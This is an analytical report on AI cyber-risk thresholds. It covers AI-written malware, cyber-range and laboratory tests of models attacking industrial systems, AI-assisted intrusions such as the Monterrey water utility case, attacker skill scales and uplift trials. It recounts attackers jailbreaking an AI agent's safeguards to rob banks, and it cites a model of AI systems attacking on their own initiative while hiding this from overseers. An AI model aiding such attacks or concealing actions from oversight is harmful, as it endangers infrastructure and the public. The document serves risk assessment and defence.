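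Physical knowledge can also matter when the malware does not control physical equipment. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes fast16, a sabotage program whose main parts date from 2005. It corrupted the results of engineering simulations, including some that apply only to nuclear weapons, without giving the engineers any sign of a problem. Choosing which results to corrupt required an understanding of weapon design.

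### Malware written with AI

Models have been most useful to attackers for the parts of malware that resemble ordinary software. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who sold ransomware for $400 to $1,200 and seemed to need Claude to write the code that encrypted files and avoided detection. In January 2026, the security firm Check Point reported on VoidLink, a set of malicious tools for the Linux servers that run cloud services. VoidLink could hide itself and be controlled remotely, and it had dozens of add-on modules. Check Point concluded that one person had probably built it with an AI coding assistant, reaching about 88,000 lines of code in under a week.

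The ransomware seller's case is closer to Microsoft's threshold, because a model helped someone who lacked the skill. VoidLink's developer appeared to be an experienced programmer, so that case mainly shows how much time a model can save an expert. Analysts used to take a large, well-organised program as a sign of a well-funded team, but VoidLink reached 88,000 lines in a week, which makes the amount of code a poor measure of the resources behind an attack.

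By the second quarter of 2026, such reports had become common. Help Net Security lists several groups from that quarter alone:

- HeartlessSoul used AI to write a remote-access program and the small programs that deliver it.
- GOFFEE attacked Russian defence companies with modules that looked like a model's work.
- Nimbus Manticore probably had AI assistance in developing a new backdoor, according to Check Point.

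The evidence that AI wrote a piece of malware is often stylistic, such as unusually tidy comments in the code. Counts of AI-written malware can therefore be too low or too high, because a careful attacker can remove those signs and a human programmer can produce them.

Attackers have now used the same help against industrial equipment. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, reports an August advisory from the American government about a campaign against Siemens programmable logic controllers (PLCs) of a type used in energy, water and agriculture. PLCs are small, rugged computers that switch pumps and valves. The attackers used known flaws and had AI-generated scripts disguised as monitoring tools. The agencies called the campaign an "active threat", but described its activity as reconnaissance and capability development. An attacker at that stage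 may be months away from causing a physical effect, or may never cause one.

### Malware that calls a model while running

In the cases above, people either used the model before the attack or directed it during the attack. A few programs instead send requests to a model from the victim's computer. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team described one such program, LAMEHUG, and linked it with moderate confidence to Russian military intelligence. LAMEHUG prompted a model hosted on Hugging Face to write commands for collecting information and documents. Google later said this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

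Other examples were less advanced than the headlines suggested. PROMPTFLUX, which Google found in 2025, was meant to use Gemini to rewrite its own code so that security products would not recognise it, but it was experimental and could not yet break into a network. PromptLock, which ESET announced as the first AI-powered ransomware, was a research prototype from New York University.

Malware that calls an AI model while it runs can adapt to a network its author has never seen. But it needs a connection to the model, and the model's provider can close the attacker's account. Attackers can avoid relying on a provider by running a downloadable model on their own server, but the malware still has to connect to that server, and well-designed industrial networks restrict such connections. Mistakes are also riskier for attackers on industrial machinery than on an office computer, because a wrong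 command to a controller may shut down the plant and alert its staff, as happened in the Triton attack.

A model might write mediocre malware but be very good at telling a simple program what to do next. An evaluator who only asks the model to write malware in advance will miss this second ability.

### Tests on simulated and physical plants

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising whole attacks. Its industrial control range, Cooling Tower, has seven steps, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. No model had completed it when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

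AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model got stuck in the IT sections of the range, so its failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack the plant. GPT-5.5 failed in the same part. If industrial knowledge were the main obstacle, one would expect the models to get through the IT sections and fail at the industrial controls. But neither model reached the controls, so these results don't show whether they would have failed there too.

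In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Cooling Tower also gives the model a foothold at the start, has no defenders, and does not penalise actions that would set off alarms. Still, Mythos Preview had gone from no successes to three in about a month, without a new product release.

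AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models can now get through a better-secured network without human help. The IT steps that stopped the earlier models on Cooling Tower would therefore probably hinder these two less.

**Work with American laboratories** began earlier, with weaker models. In the summer of 2025, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude Sonnet 4 to recreate cyberattacks on a model water treatment plant that combines real controls with a simulated process. The laboratory estimated that the work took three hours instead of several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*. When a tool the researchers had supplied failed, Claude found another known way to do the same thing.

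The laboratory's researchers were experts recreating attacks to improve defences, and they had built tools that turned plain-language requests into actions on the network. The result is good evidence that a model speeds up experts, but much weaker evidence about what a beginner could do without those tools or a clear idea of what to ask for.

Booz Allen, an American consultancy, more recently tested AI models on real machinery in an isolated laboratory. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. They navigated unfamiliar industrial systems, adapted when blocked, and moved physical equipment within minutes. In one case, they got from a compromised machine at the edge of the network to the control network in just over 16 minutes, whereas the attackers at the Saudi petrochemical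 plant took almost a year to reach the safety system.

That comparison overstates the models' abilities, because the Saudi attackers had to stay hidden in a working company, and a laboratory is smaller than a refinery. Moving equipment is also much easier than damaging it. A plant's operators move equipment all day, but to cause damage, an attacker must make a movement that the process cannot tolerate and that no safety device will stop.

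Frenos, a security company, tested whether models could plan such attacks on paper. It gave ten models an objective and information about a target, and asked them to work out the steps. The research included 2,520 attempts to construct complete plans, according to *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026). Three models succeeded in about 90% of attempts, while three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9%. Among models that anyone can download, the best American one succeeded in 5.2% of attempts and the best foreign one in 36.2%.

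These gaps are hard to interpret because Frenos did not name the models. A model that refuses to plan an attack also fails the test, so some of the gaps may come from safeguards rather than a lack of knowledge. A plan that looks right can also fail when the attacker encounters an unexpected device. But Frenos used a fairly simple setup, and its co-founder Harry Thomas thinks better tools would have raised the scores.

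The foreign downloadable model's score may matter most, because no company can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. In July, AISI estimated that the best downloadable model was four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. If the gap is the same on Cooling Tower, a downloadable model might complete it around the end of 2026.

Some of the tests used devices that attackers are already probing. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, describes a report in which Claude could help hackers plan attacks on the programmable logic controllers (PLCs) used by water utilities. Small utilities keep these controllers for many years, so a method that works on a common controller may work in many places.

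### The intrusion at Monterrey's water utility

The best-documented case of AI-assisted hacking at a utility comes from Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of data. One victim was the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. The security firm Gambit recovered the attacker's materials, and the industrial-security firm Dragos examined more than 350 files from the operation, mostly malicious scripts written by AI.

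According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, Claude did most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models analysed the stolen data. Claude wrote the attacker's main tool, a 17,000-line program with 49 modules, and kept improving it as parts failed. Claude also turned a basic remote-control system into one of professional quality within two days. Together, these tools could spread and be controlled remotely, but their purpose was to steal data. Whether they count as complex malware depends on whether copying data is a payload. Either way, a theft like this falls outside Microsoft's High level.

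While exploring the office network, Claude found a server that connected that network to the plant's equipment. The attacker had shown no interest in industrial systems before then. Claude identified the server's function, classified it as a valuable target, and researched the manufacturer's documents. It then tried to guess the password and failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the plant's operational technology.

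A reasonably good password stopped this part of an operation that had worked against government bodies across the country. Dragos concluded that the attacker had used well-known techniques very quickly, and that current models provide no new abilities specific to industrial systems. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks and recommends more of it, so it might have gained from a more frightening conclusion, which makes this one more credible. However, the attack took place before Mythos Preview and Astra, so it doesn't show what those models would have done with the server.

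Help Net Security goes further, concluding that by pointing out the server Claude supplied "exactly the ingredient" whose lack has kept attacks on machinery rare. This seems to go too far. Claude recognised a way into the plant at Monterrey, but it never got the chance to show whether it knew which pump to stop and what would happen when it stopped.

### How much an attacker needs to know about the plant

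Kaspersky's review of roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026 supports the view that attackers are still limited mainly by their knowledge of the industrial process. Help Net Security reports that most of the attacks were ordinary phishing, backdoors and ransomware, and few reached the machinery. Kaspersky's researchers called many modern attempts on industrial automation "timid, lazy, or clumsy".

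At an Israeli food producer, an intruder used the refrigeration system's own controls to destroy its compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. The incident response firm Profero blames a group directed by the Iranian state. ZionSiphon, a program aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, deleted itself because of a mistake in its targeting check. It could copy itself to USB sticks, but it would not have affected the water even without that mistake, because its developers had not finished the code meant to control the equipment.

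Help Net Security attributes the difference to knowledge of the machinery, which is plausible but not certain. The intruder at the food producer may have understood refrigeration, or may have changed settings until something broke. ZionSiphon's developers may have been poor programmers, and an AI model could probably have fixed their targeting check in seconds. The malware's missing payload is better evidence for this explanation, because writing one requires some knowledge of how a treatment plant behaves.

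Gathering that knowledge takes even capable groups a long time. SecurityBrief US reports that a group Dragos calls KAMACITE spent March to July 2025 scanning industrial devices in the United States, including "entire control loops", the sets of sensors, controllers and machines that keep a process steady. A model can shorten some of this work. One specialist quoted in TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* worries that AI can take in public technical drawings and process manuals, so that anyone determined enough could learn how the loops work. But public manuals describe a type of equipment, and there may be no written record of how a particular waterworks has connected it or what the staff do when a reading looks odd.

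However, many attackers have stopped a service without such knowledge. In December 2015, a year before Industroyer, intruders took over the operators' controls at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. They had prepared for months, but they needed no special malware to open the breakers. Locking office computers was enough to stop the Colonial Pipeline.

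SANS, a security training organisation, says defenders have often concentrated on the controllers, when the weak point was the systems that operators use to see and manage the process. If those systems fail, operations suffer, wherever the malware is. At the small-town waterworks, a wiper on two control-room computers might force the staff to run the pumps by hand, even if the attacker did nothing to the pumps themselves.

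It is unclear how long operators could run their systems manually. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security*, cites a SANS survey in which only 15% of respondents said that their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. A utility that could keep water flowing for a week, but at reduced pressure, would count among the other 85% because it would not be fully sustaining operations.

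Many attackers do not have to go through an office network, because the controllers are directly reachable from the internet. Help Net Security reports that since at least March 2026, a group that American agencies believe to be affiliated with Iran has reached controllers in government facilities, water systems and the energy sector without using any exploit. The group copied files from the devices and changed the data on operators' displays. Geller (2026), in *Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow*, reports that such campaigns have done little to reduce the amount of important infrastructure left online.

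Most of this probing only reads data. Between September and November 2025, the network-security firm Cato counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read data from industrial devices at 14,426 addresses in 70 countries. All the attempts to change data came from a single machine. Reading data is easy and carries little risk, and the attackers may not have needed to do more. But if most of them hold back because they don't know which values to change, an AI model that explains the readings could lead some of them to commit sabotage.

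For Microsoft's High level, the record of crude attacks matters more than the scarcity of process knowledge, because stopping a service for a few days can be highly disruptive and has repeatedly taken little understanding of the plant. Lasting physical damage or harm to people, by contrast, has required process knowledge, testing, and a way past the safety systems. The Polish attack fell between the two, since it ruined controllers but no customer lost heat.

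"Complex malware" is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous either kind of attack is to infrastructure. A crude shutdown may not need it, and the difficult part of causing lasting damage is tailoring the payload to a particular plant. An evaluator comparing attackers with and without a model could learn more by testing them on a plant with working safety systems, and measuring how long the service stays down and what the owner has to replace.

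## Who a low-to-medium skilled attacker is

To test whether a model can guide a low-to-medium skilled attacker through a highly disruptive attack, an evaluator has to decide who counts as one. Microsoft does not define these skill levels for cyberattacks. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it says an expert has "PhD level education in related fields" and a medium-skilled person has, for example, an education in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. It does not define "low-skilled" there either.

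Education is a poor measure of hacking skill. Someone with a doctorate in computer science may never have broken into a system, while Lapsus$, a loose group that included several teenagers, got into the systems of Microsoft, Nvidia and other large technology companies in 2022.

Two other companies define the attacker by undergraduate-level skill, but in different subjects. Amazon describes a person with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations, who has presumably practised attacks in a laboratory. Magic describes a "talented Computer Science undergrad", who may write excellent software but know little about attacking it. Under Magic's threshold, this student has three months and $1 million of computing power, and must have a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. The tenfold reduction in cost applies to an expert attacker.

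The attacker's skill is easy to confuse with the model's. Jackson and colleagues list Meta and Google DeepMind among the companies concerned with highly skilled attackers, although neither company says in its threshold who the attacker is. Meta uses the level of "a professional cyber expert" to describe what the model can do.

### RAND's scale of attackers

In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, published a five-level scale for comparing attackers, to help AI companies protect their models' weights from theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same levels to the theft of research ideas. Each level sets an approximate upper limit on an operation's resources. The last column is a rough calculation from RAND's descriptions. It assumes 40-hour weeks and counts "several" days as five, "several" weeks or months as four, and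 "years" as three.

| Level | People | Expertise | Time | Budget | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur attempts | 1 | Some limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | 40 |
| 2. Professional opportunistic efforts | 1 | Broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | 160 |
| 3. Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | 10 | Experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | 7,000 |
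| 4. Standard operations by leading state institutions | 100 | Experienced in several professions | A year | $10 million | 200,000 |
| 5. Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | 6 million |

"Low-to-medium skilled" probably corresponds to level 1 and some of level 2. The scale is too coarse at the bottom for a more precise match, because level 1 covers everyone from a complete beginner to someone with a little professional experience. That difference hardly matters to a company protecting its own secrets, but it matters a great deal for a threshold based on how much a model helps an attacker, since a beginner may not know what to ask the model for.

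Microsoft's framework cites RAND's levels as a guide to protecting unreleased models. It also requires High-rated models to have security that would stop most cybercrime groups and insiders, which is roughly RAND's level 3. Microsoft could use the same scale of attackers to specify which ones its cyber threshold refers to.

RAND acknowledges that attackers differ in funding, expertise, workforce, existing access and infrastructure, and that it has simplified these into one scale. Magic's student doesn't fit a single level on that scale, because the student's knowledge belongs at level 1 or 2 but the $1 million budget is that of a crime syndicate.

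### Four things that "skill" combines

For a cyber threshold, it helps to separate technical knowledge, money and computing power, time and staff, and willingness to cause harm. An attacker can have plenty of one and little of another:

| Person or group | Technical knowledge | Money and computing power | Time and staff | Willingness to cause harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic's imaginary student | Moderate | High | Three months, alone | Assumed |
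| A sewage-control contractor in Australia, 2000 | High, for one system | Low | Months, alone | High |
| The volunteers at DIVD, who report flaws to owners | High | Low | Moderate | None |
| North Korean operatives in foreign technology jobs | Low, in some cases | State backing | High | Mainly to earn money for the state |
| A buyer of ready-made ransomware | Low | Enough to pay the seller | Low | For profit |

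An Australian contractor had worked for the firm that installed sewage controls in Maroochy Shire, Queensland. After the local council turned him down for a job, he sent radio commands to its pumping stations, spilling about 800,000 litres of raw sewage into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel. He had no team and little money. He might have scored as medium-skilled at best on a general test of hacking, but he knew the system and had a grudge.

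Jackson and colleagues report that North Korean operatives with minimal coding ability use AI to keep engineering jobs at Fortune 500 companies. An evaluator who looked only at the operatives' technical knowledge would call them low-skilled and overlook the state organisation behind them.

A model can supply knowledge, and agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) can replace some of the staff. Agents cost money, but usually less than a team of professionals. A model does not make anyone want to cut off a town's water, but it may remove one obstacle for someone who does, because needing fewer accomplices means fewer people who might refuse or go to the police.

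Microsoft could resolve much of the uncertainty by describing one or two attackers in these terms. For example, it could describe a person who can write simple programs but has never broken into a network, works alone for a month, has $10,000 to spend and is determined to do damage. Evaluators could recruit people who match this description except for the determination to do damage, and have them play the attacker on a simulated plant.

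### The 10,000-hour estimate

One way to judge how far a model would have to carry such a person is to count the labour in a state-level operation. The forum post *Modelling large-scale cyber attacks from advanced AI systems with Advanced Persistent Threats* (2023) puts it at no less than 10,000 hours for high-value targets such as government departments and critical infrastructure. (An advanced persistent threat is a skilled, usually state-linked group that may stay inside a network for months.)

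The calculation starts with SolarWinds, an operation discovered in 2020 in which hackers linked to Russia hid malware in a software company's updates and spied on American government departments. Technology executives told the Senate that at least 1,000 engineers had taken part. The post reduces this to 200, because hackers had breached the executives' own companies and the executives had a reason to exaggerate. It then assumes that each person did the equivalent of eight full weeks' work during the 14-month operation:

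200 people × 40 hours × 8 weeks = 64,000 hours

Large groups also run their attacks through servers around the world, sometimes more than 1,000. The post estimates that acquiring these servers takes at least 10,000 hours, but describes this figure as an intuition. It also cites the longer of the two estimates for Stuxnet, which comes to 40,000 to 60,000 hours at 2,000 hours a year.

The estimate is useful only as an order of magnitude, because nobody outside the SolarWinds operation knows how many people worked on it. A team of 50 would reduce the total to 16,000 hours. Commenters on the post suggested a range from a few thousand hours or less for an outstanding team to hundreds of thousands for a poor one. On RAND's scale, 10,000 hours is a little more work than a crime syndicate's operation and about 250 times as much as an amateur's.

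A model could cover that distance quickly if it were good enough. The post divides the hours of work, W, by the number of agents, N, their speed compared with a person, V, and the share of their actions that serves the attack, F:

T = W ÷ (N × V × F)

The post is about AI systems that attack on their own initiative and hide it from their overseers, so it usually sets F at about 1%. Agents working for a human attacker have nothing to hide from that person, so F could be close to 100%. At 100%, ten agents working at five times human speed would do 10,000 hours of human work in 200 hours, or just over eight days.

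That result assumes that every agent is as capable as a skilled hacker, that the work divides neatly among them, and that nobody has to wait. The SolarWinds attackers had to wait for customers to install the infected update, and more agents would not have shortened that wait. More agents also would not give an attacker a matching turbine to test malware on.

Ten thousand hours is also far more than some highly disruptive attacks need. The criminals who shut down Change Healthcare got in by using a stolen password on a remote-access service without multi-factor authentication. Microsoft's High level does not require an operation on the scale of SolarWinds, so a model could reach it by giving a low-to-medium skilled attacker much less help than such an operation would take.

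### What less skilled attackers have done with AI

In 2025, one criminal used Claude to steal data from 17 organisations in about a month and demanded ransoms of up to $500,000. According to Jackson and colleagues, Claude searched for ways in, broke into networks, collected passwords, wrote malware that avoided detection and drafted a ransom note for each victim. They say the attacker had limited technical skills, but Anthropic, which investigated the case, called the attacker "sophisticated" when it announced the campaign. The case is good evidence that one person with a model can do a team's work, but this disagreement makes it doubtful evidence of what beginners can do. The campaign falls outside Microsoft's High level because the attacker threatened to publish the data instead of locking the victims' computers.

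The attacker in a June 2026 case was more clearly a beginner. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the attacker breached 14 companies while Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did the hands-on work. Such break-ins fall in the gap between Microsoft's Medium and High levels.

The largest campaign provides the least evidence about the attacker's skill. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacker whose agents broke into the websites of more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere, within a couple of weeks. The agents ran on Cairn, a free tool that also appeared in the attack on a medical imaging program. Snorre Fagerland of the security firm NorForge watched the campaign through a copy of Cairn the hacker had left exposed, and says the agents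 could complete intrusions without human help. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took.

According to Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026), researchers estimated that the hacker's campaign cost about $5,000. That is less than $50 per company, whereas RAND assumes that even an amateur has $1,000 to spend on a single operation. However skilled the hacker was, a lack of money or staff was no longer much of an obstacle to attacking ordinary company websites.

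*A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks* (Faisal, November) describes a French speaker with almost no technical skill who attacked more than 50 European banks, insurers and town halls over nine days. The attacker got around an AI agent's safeguards, and the agent then wrote the tools. The account comes from the security firm SOCRadar, which found the attacker's instructions and 10 gigabytes of stolen data on an open server.

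The attacker typed 1,801 instructions, or about 200 a day, and the agent sent 5,779 requests to its model, about three for each instruction. That looks more like constant supervision than autonomous operation. The attacker had little knowledge but was persistent and had plenty of time. A test that gave novices an afternoon with a model would not show what such a person can do.

The October and November attackers were both found because they left their tools exposed. This carelessness does not count against a High rating, because Microsoft's wording refers to the ability to "create and conduct" an attack and does not include avoiding detection. The evidence is skewed, however, because researchers are more likely to find careless attackers than careful ones, and they rarely hear of beginners who asked a model for help and failed. The cases prove that weak attackers can use AI to break into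 many organisations, but not how often such attempts succeed. The reported harm was mostly break-ins and stolen data, and there is no sign that any of these attackers stopped an essential service.

Guru and colleagues studied banned Claude accounts and gave each one a risk score that combined the threat from the user, the model's contribution and the likely impact. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. In the second half, more people of low and medium skill used Claude during live operations, whereas earlier they had mostly used it to prepare.

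Better detection may explain some of that increase. Claude also graded the users' skill from their prompts and tools, so it could have graded an expert who typed lazy instructions as a novice. Even so, the weak correlation is a reason for evaluators not to assume that the most skilled users are the most dangerous.

### Which attackers a threshold should track

The Frontier Model Forum admits that frameworks generally do not discuss how highly skilled, well-resourced groups might use AI, although such groups "may be most capable of enabling the greatest harm". Microsoft's Critical level and Magic's threshold of a tenfold cost reduction are exceptions.

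Frameworks can reasonably concentrate on weaker attackers, because there are many more of them and they are harder to deter. A government can threaten another state with sanctions or retaliation, but such threats do little to deter an unknown individual who does not expect to be found. The Forum adds that skilled groups may get less immediate value from AI and pay more attention to international norms.

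States, groups linked to them or organised criminals were probably behind all the major attacks from Stuxnet to the attack in Poland, and no lone beginner has done anything comparable. But most of this record dates from before beginners had capable AI models to help them, so it does not establish what they will do with one.

NotPetya and the Polish attacks show that deterrence is also less reliable than the argument for focusing on weaker attackers suggests. Not every weak attacker wants to cause a disaster, either. After the Colonial Pipeline shutdown, the group responsible said that it wanted money and had not meant to create problems for society. Far fewer people would deliberately stop a water supply than can subscribe to a model, though the unfinished malware aimed at Israeli water plants shows that some would.

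The claim that experts gain little from AI looks the weakest. Claude greatly sped up experts' work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, and it did most of the tactical work in the state-run espionage campaign GTG-1002. Jackson and colleagues warn that a company may underestimate the risk if it tests a model without considering what an expert could do with it. For example, it might correctly find that the model is little use to beginners but miss that it lets a state group attack ten power companies in the time one used to take.

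The Forum leaves open whether a threshold should count the combined effect of many novices or the help that one attacker gets towards a large attack. OpenAI's High threshold is mainly about the combined effect, while Microsoft's describes a single attacker. A thousand beginners who each shut down a clinic's booking system for a day might do more total harm than one group that blacks out a city for an hour, but none of them alone would clearly meet Microsoft's threshold. Comparing these cases requires an estimate of the expected harm from each, which depends on how many people would actually carry out an attack. That number is probably the hardest to estimate.

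## How much help counts as meaningful uplift

Microsoft requires "meaningful uplift" for a High rating but does not say how much help is meaningful or how to measure it. Uplift is the change a model makes to an attacker's results, compared with a baseline in which the attacker has only the tools and knowledge available without the model. The change may be in the chance of success, the time an attack takes or its cost. If the chance of success is p₀ at the baseline and p₁ with the model, uplift can mean either the difference, p₁ − p₀, or the ratio, p₁ ÷ p₀.

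The difference and the ratio can rank the same cases in opposite orders. In this example with invented numbers, a thousand novices and twenty skilled teams each attempt one attack a year.

| | A thousand novices | Twenty skilled teams |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success without the model | 0.1% | 20% |
| Chance of success with the model | 1% | 30% |
| Ratio | 10 | 1.5 |
| Difference | 0.9 percentage points | 10 percentage points |
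| Expected successes a year | From 1 to 10 | From 4 to 6 |
| Damage per success | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Added harm a year | $90 million | $2 billion |

The novices rank first by ratio and the teams by difference. The novices also account for more of the added successes (nine, compared with the teams' two), but the teams add over twenty times as much harm. An evaluator could make either group look like the main problem by reporting only one of these figures.

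Added harm is the closest measure of what matters, but it depends on numbers that nobody knows well. If a successful team did $45 million of damage instead of $1 billion, the two groups would add the same harm. The table also assumes that the number of attackers stays the same. If access to the model led new people to try, each newcomer would add $100,000 of expected damage (1% of $10 million), and with about 19,000 newcomers, the novices would add as much harm as the teams.

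A model that only made familiar methods work better for skilled teams could add $2 billion of expected harm a year without reaching the High or Critical level in Microsoft's framework. High covers only help to less skilled attackers, and Critical requires the model to provide new strategies when the attackers are experts.

Ratios are also misleading at the extremes. A beginner whose chance of success rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand has a hundredfold uplift but will still almost certainly fail. The skilled teams, who start at 20%, can get at most a fivefold uplift, even from a model that makes every attack succeed.

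Measuring uplift by cost can give a different answer again. The expected cost of a success is the cost of one attempt divided by the chance that it works. If an attempt costs $50,000 and works 5% of the time, a success costs $1 million on average. If a model cuts the cost of an attempt to $10,000 and raises the chance of success to 10%, the average falls to $100,000. That is the tenfold reduction in Magic's threshold, although the chance of success has only doubled.

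According to Jackson and colleagues, the trial version of OpenAI's framework also included a number, suggesting that a model could be high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks. OpenAI later removed the figure, and Jackson and colleagues do not know why.

### The choice of baseline

The size of an uplift depends on the baseline. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI system researched people and sent them phishing messages, and 54% of the recipients clicked, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. Human experts did about as well as the AI. The AI's uplift was therefore 42 percentage points over ordinary phishing and roughly zero over an expert.

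OpenAI uses a "net new" test to decide whether a whole category of risk, such as cybersecurity, belongs in its framework. Under this test, a harm counts only if the same attacker, using existing tools, could not already cause it on the same scale and at the same cost. OpenAI gives the tools of 2021 as an example. The High threshold for cyberattacks instead refers to "existing bottlenecks" without giving a baseline date, and OpenAI does not say whether a bottleneck still exists once a rival's model has removed it.

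Amazon measures uplift against publicly available research and tools. It sets no date for this baseline, so the baseline rises as those resources improve. Microsoft compares a model with currently available tools and information, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Amazon's wording probably covers open-weight models too, since they are publicly available tools.

Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of stopping a town's water supply with 2021 tools, an 8% chance with today's best free model, and a 10% chance with a new model. The new model gives a tenfold uplift over the 2021 baseline. Microsoft's baseline is today's best free model, so the uplift over it is only 1.25-fold, or two percentage points, which an evaluator might well not call meaningful.

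A moving baseline can therefore let the total risk grow without any single model crossing the threshold. If ten successive models each raise the novice's chance by a quarter, and each becomes part of the baseline for the next, the chance rises from 1% to 9.3%. A company that set its threshold at a 1.5-fold uplift would approve all ten. Jackson and colleagues warn that comparing new models with earlier ones, instead of with people working without AI, can gradually normalise risks that nobody would have accepted at the start.

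The usual reply is that if attackers can already download a model that gives them an 8% chance of success, a company that withholds an equally capable model deprives its honest customers without protecting the waterworks. This is a good argument when deciding whether to release one model, but only if the alternative is equivalent in practice. An open-weight model may need expensive hardware, and a rival's commercial model may refuse to help, or the rival may report the user.

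The argument that a model adds nothing to what attackers can already use is weaker when several companies make it at once. If two companies release equally capable models, each can truthfully say that its model gives attackers no more help than the other's. Neither release then counts as increasing risk, even though attackers would be worse off if both companies had held back.

A company could avoid much of this problem by reporting uplift against both a fixed baseline and a current one. The fixed baseline would show how much more dangerous the world had become, while the current one would show how much a single release would change. OpenAI already partly separates the two, since it uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline for deciding what to track but considers rivals' releases when deciding which safeguards are enough.

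### Trials with and without AI

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give two groups the same tasks but let only one use AI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of this kind that RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the 157 participants could use leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The tasks formed three attack chains covering networks, operating systems, and the discovery and exploitation of software flaws.

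On the easiest chain, the share of novices who finished was 18 percentage points higher with access to AI than without it. Among technically trained participants, it was 5 points higher. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The differences between participants with and without AI were generally not statistically significant, so they could be due to chance.

The trial was too small to give more than weak evidence either way on whether AI helped novices. If the participants fell into two equal skill groups, each comparison was between about 39 people with AI and 39 without, which gives a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points in either direction. The true uplift for novices could then be anything from nothing to nearly 40 points.

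The novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. The researchers call this "onboarding" uplift, because the model seemed to give people the basic skills or the motivation to continue. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. These differences were not statistically significant either, and they exclude everyone who failed.

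Safeguards probably reduced the uplift that the trial measured, so the same models without safeguards may provide more. The models refused requests from half of the people who had AI, and 40% of those people had to ask at least three more times.

These results were out of date by the time RAND published them in May 2026. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using models that were public in April. It solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, while the human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers gave it simple instructions with no real security knowledge and intervened only when a process got stuck.

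This second test had no novices and no control group, so it did not measure uplift directly. But if novices can install the program and type similar instructions, their success rate on the harder chains could rise from almost zero to almost 100%. The targets had no active defenses, though, and one model saved time and money by using access that another model had left behind.

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how a coding agent affects penetration testing, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The researchers matched 40 participants in pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly chose one member of each pair to have access to Claude Code running a DeepSeek model. Each participant had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network, which had an outer part facing the internet and several internal parts, and earned more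 points for more serious findings. The researchers also ran the same agent without a person.

| | People without AI | People with AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 27 | 66 | 76 |
| Average number of findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Broke into the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Attacked systems outside the agreed limits | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The size of the effect is less certain. The share of people who gained access to the internal network was 50 percentage points higher with AI, but with only twenty people in each group, the margin of error is roughly 26 points either way. The highest score, 158, came from someone working without AI.

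The agent scored higher than the average person with AI but never reached the internal network. For infrastructure, reaching that network may matter more than the score, because an intruder at the waterworks has to get from the office network to the systems that control treatment. Testing only the agent would have underestimated what people could do with it.

Even so, developers and researchers often estimate uplift by testing the model alone. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) gives models capture-the-flag challenges and uses the results as a proxy for how much a human attacker would gain. This is cheaper than recruiting people, and RAND's second test shows it can reveal a danger long before anyone could organise another trial. Testing the model alone works best when the model can do the whole task, and worst when a person has to choose the next target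 or notice that the agent is stuck.

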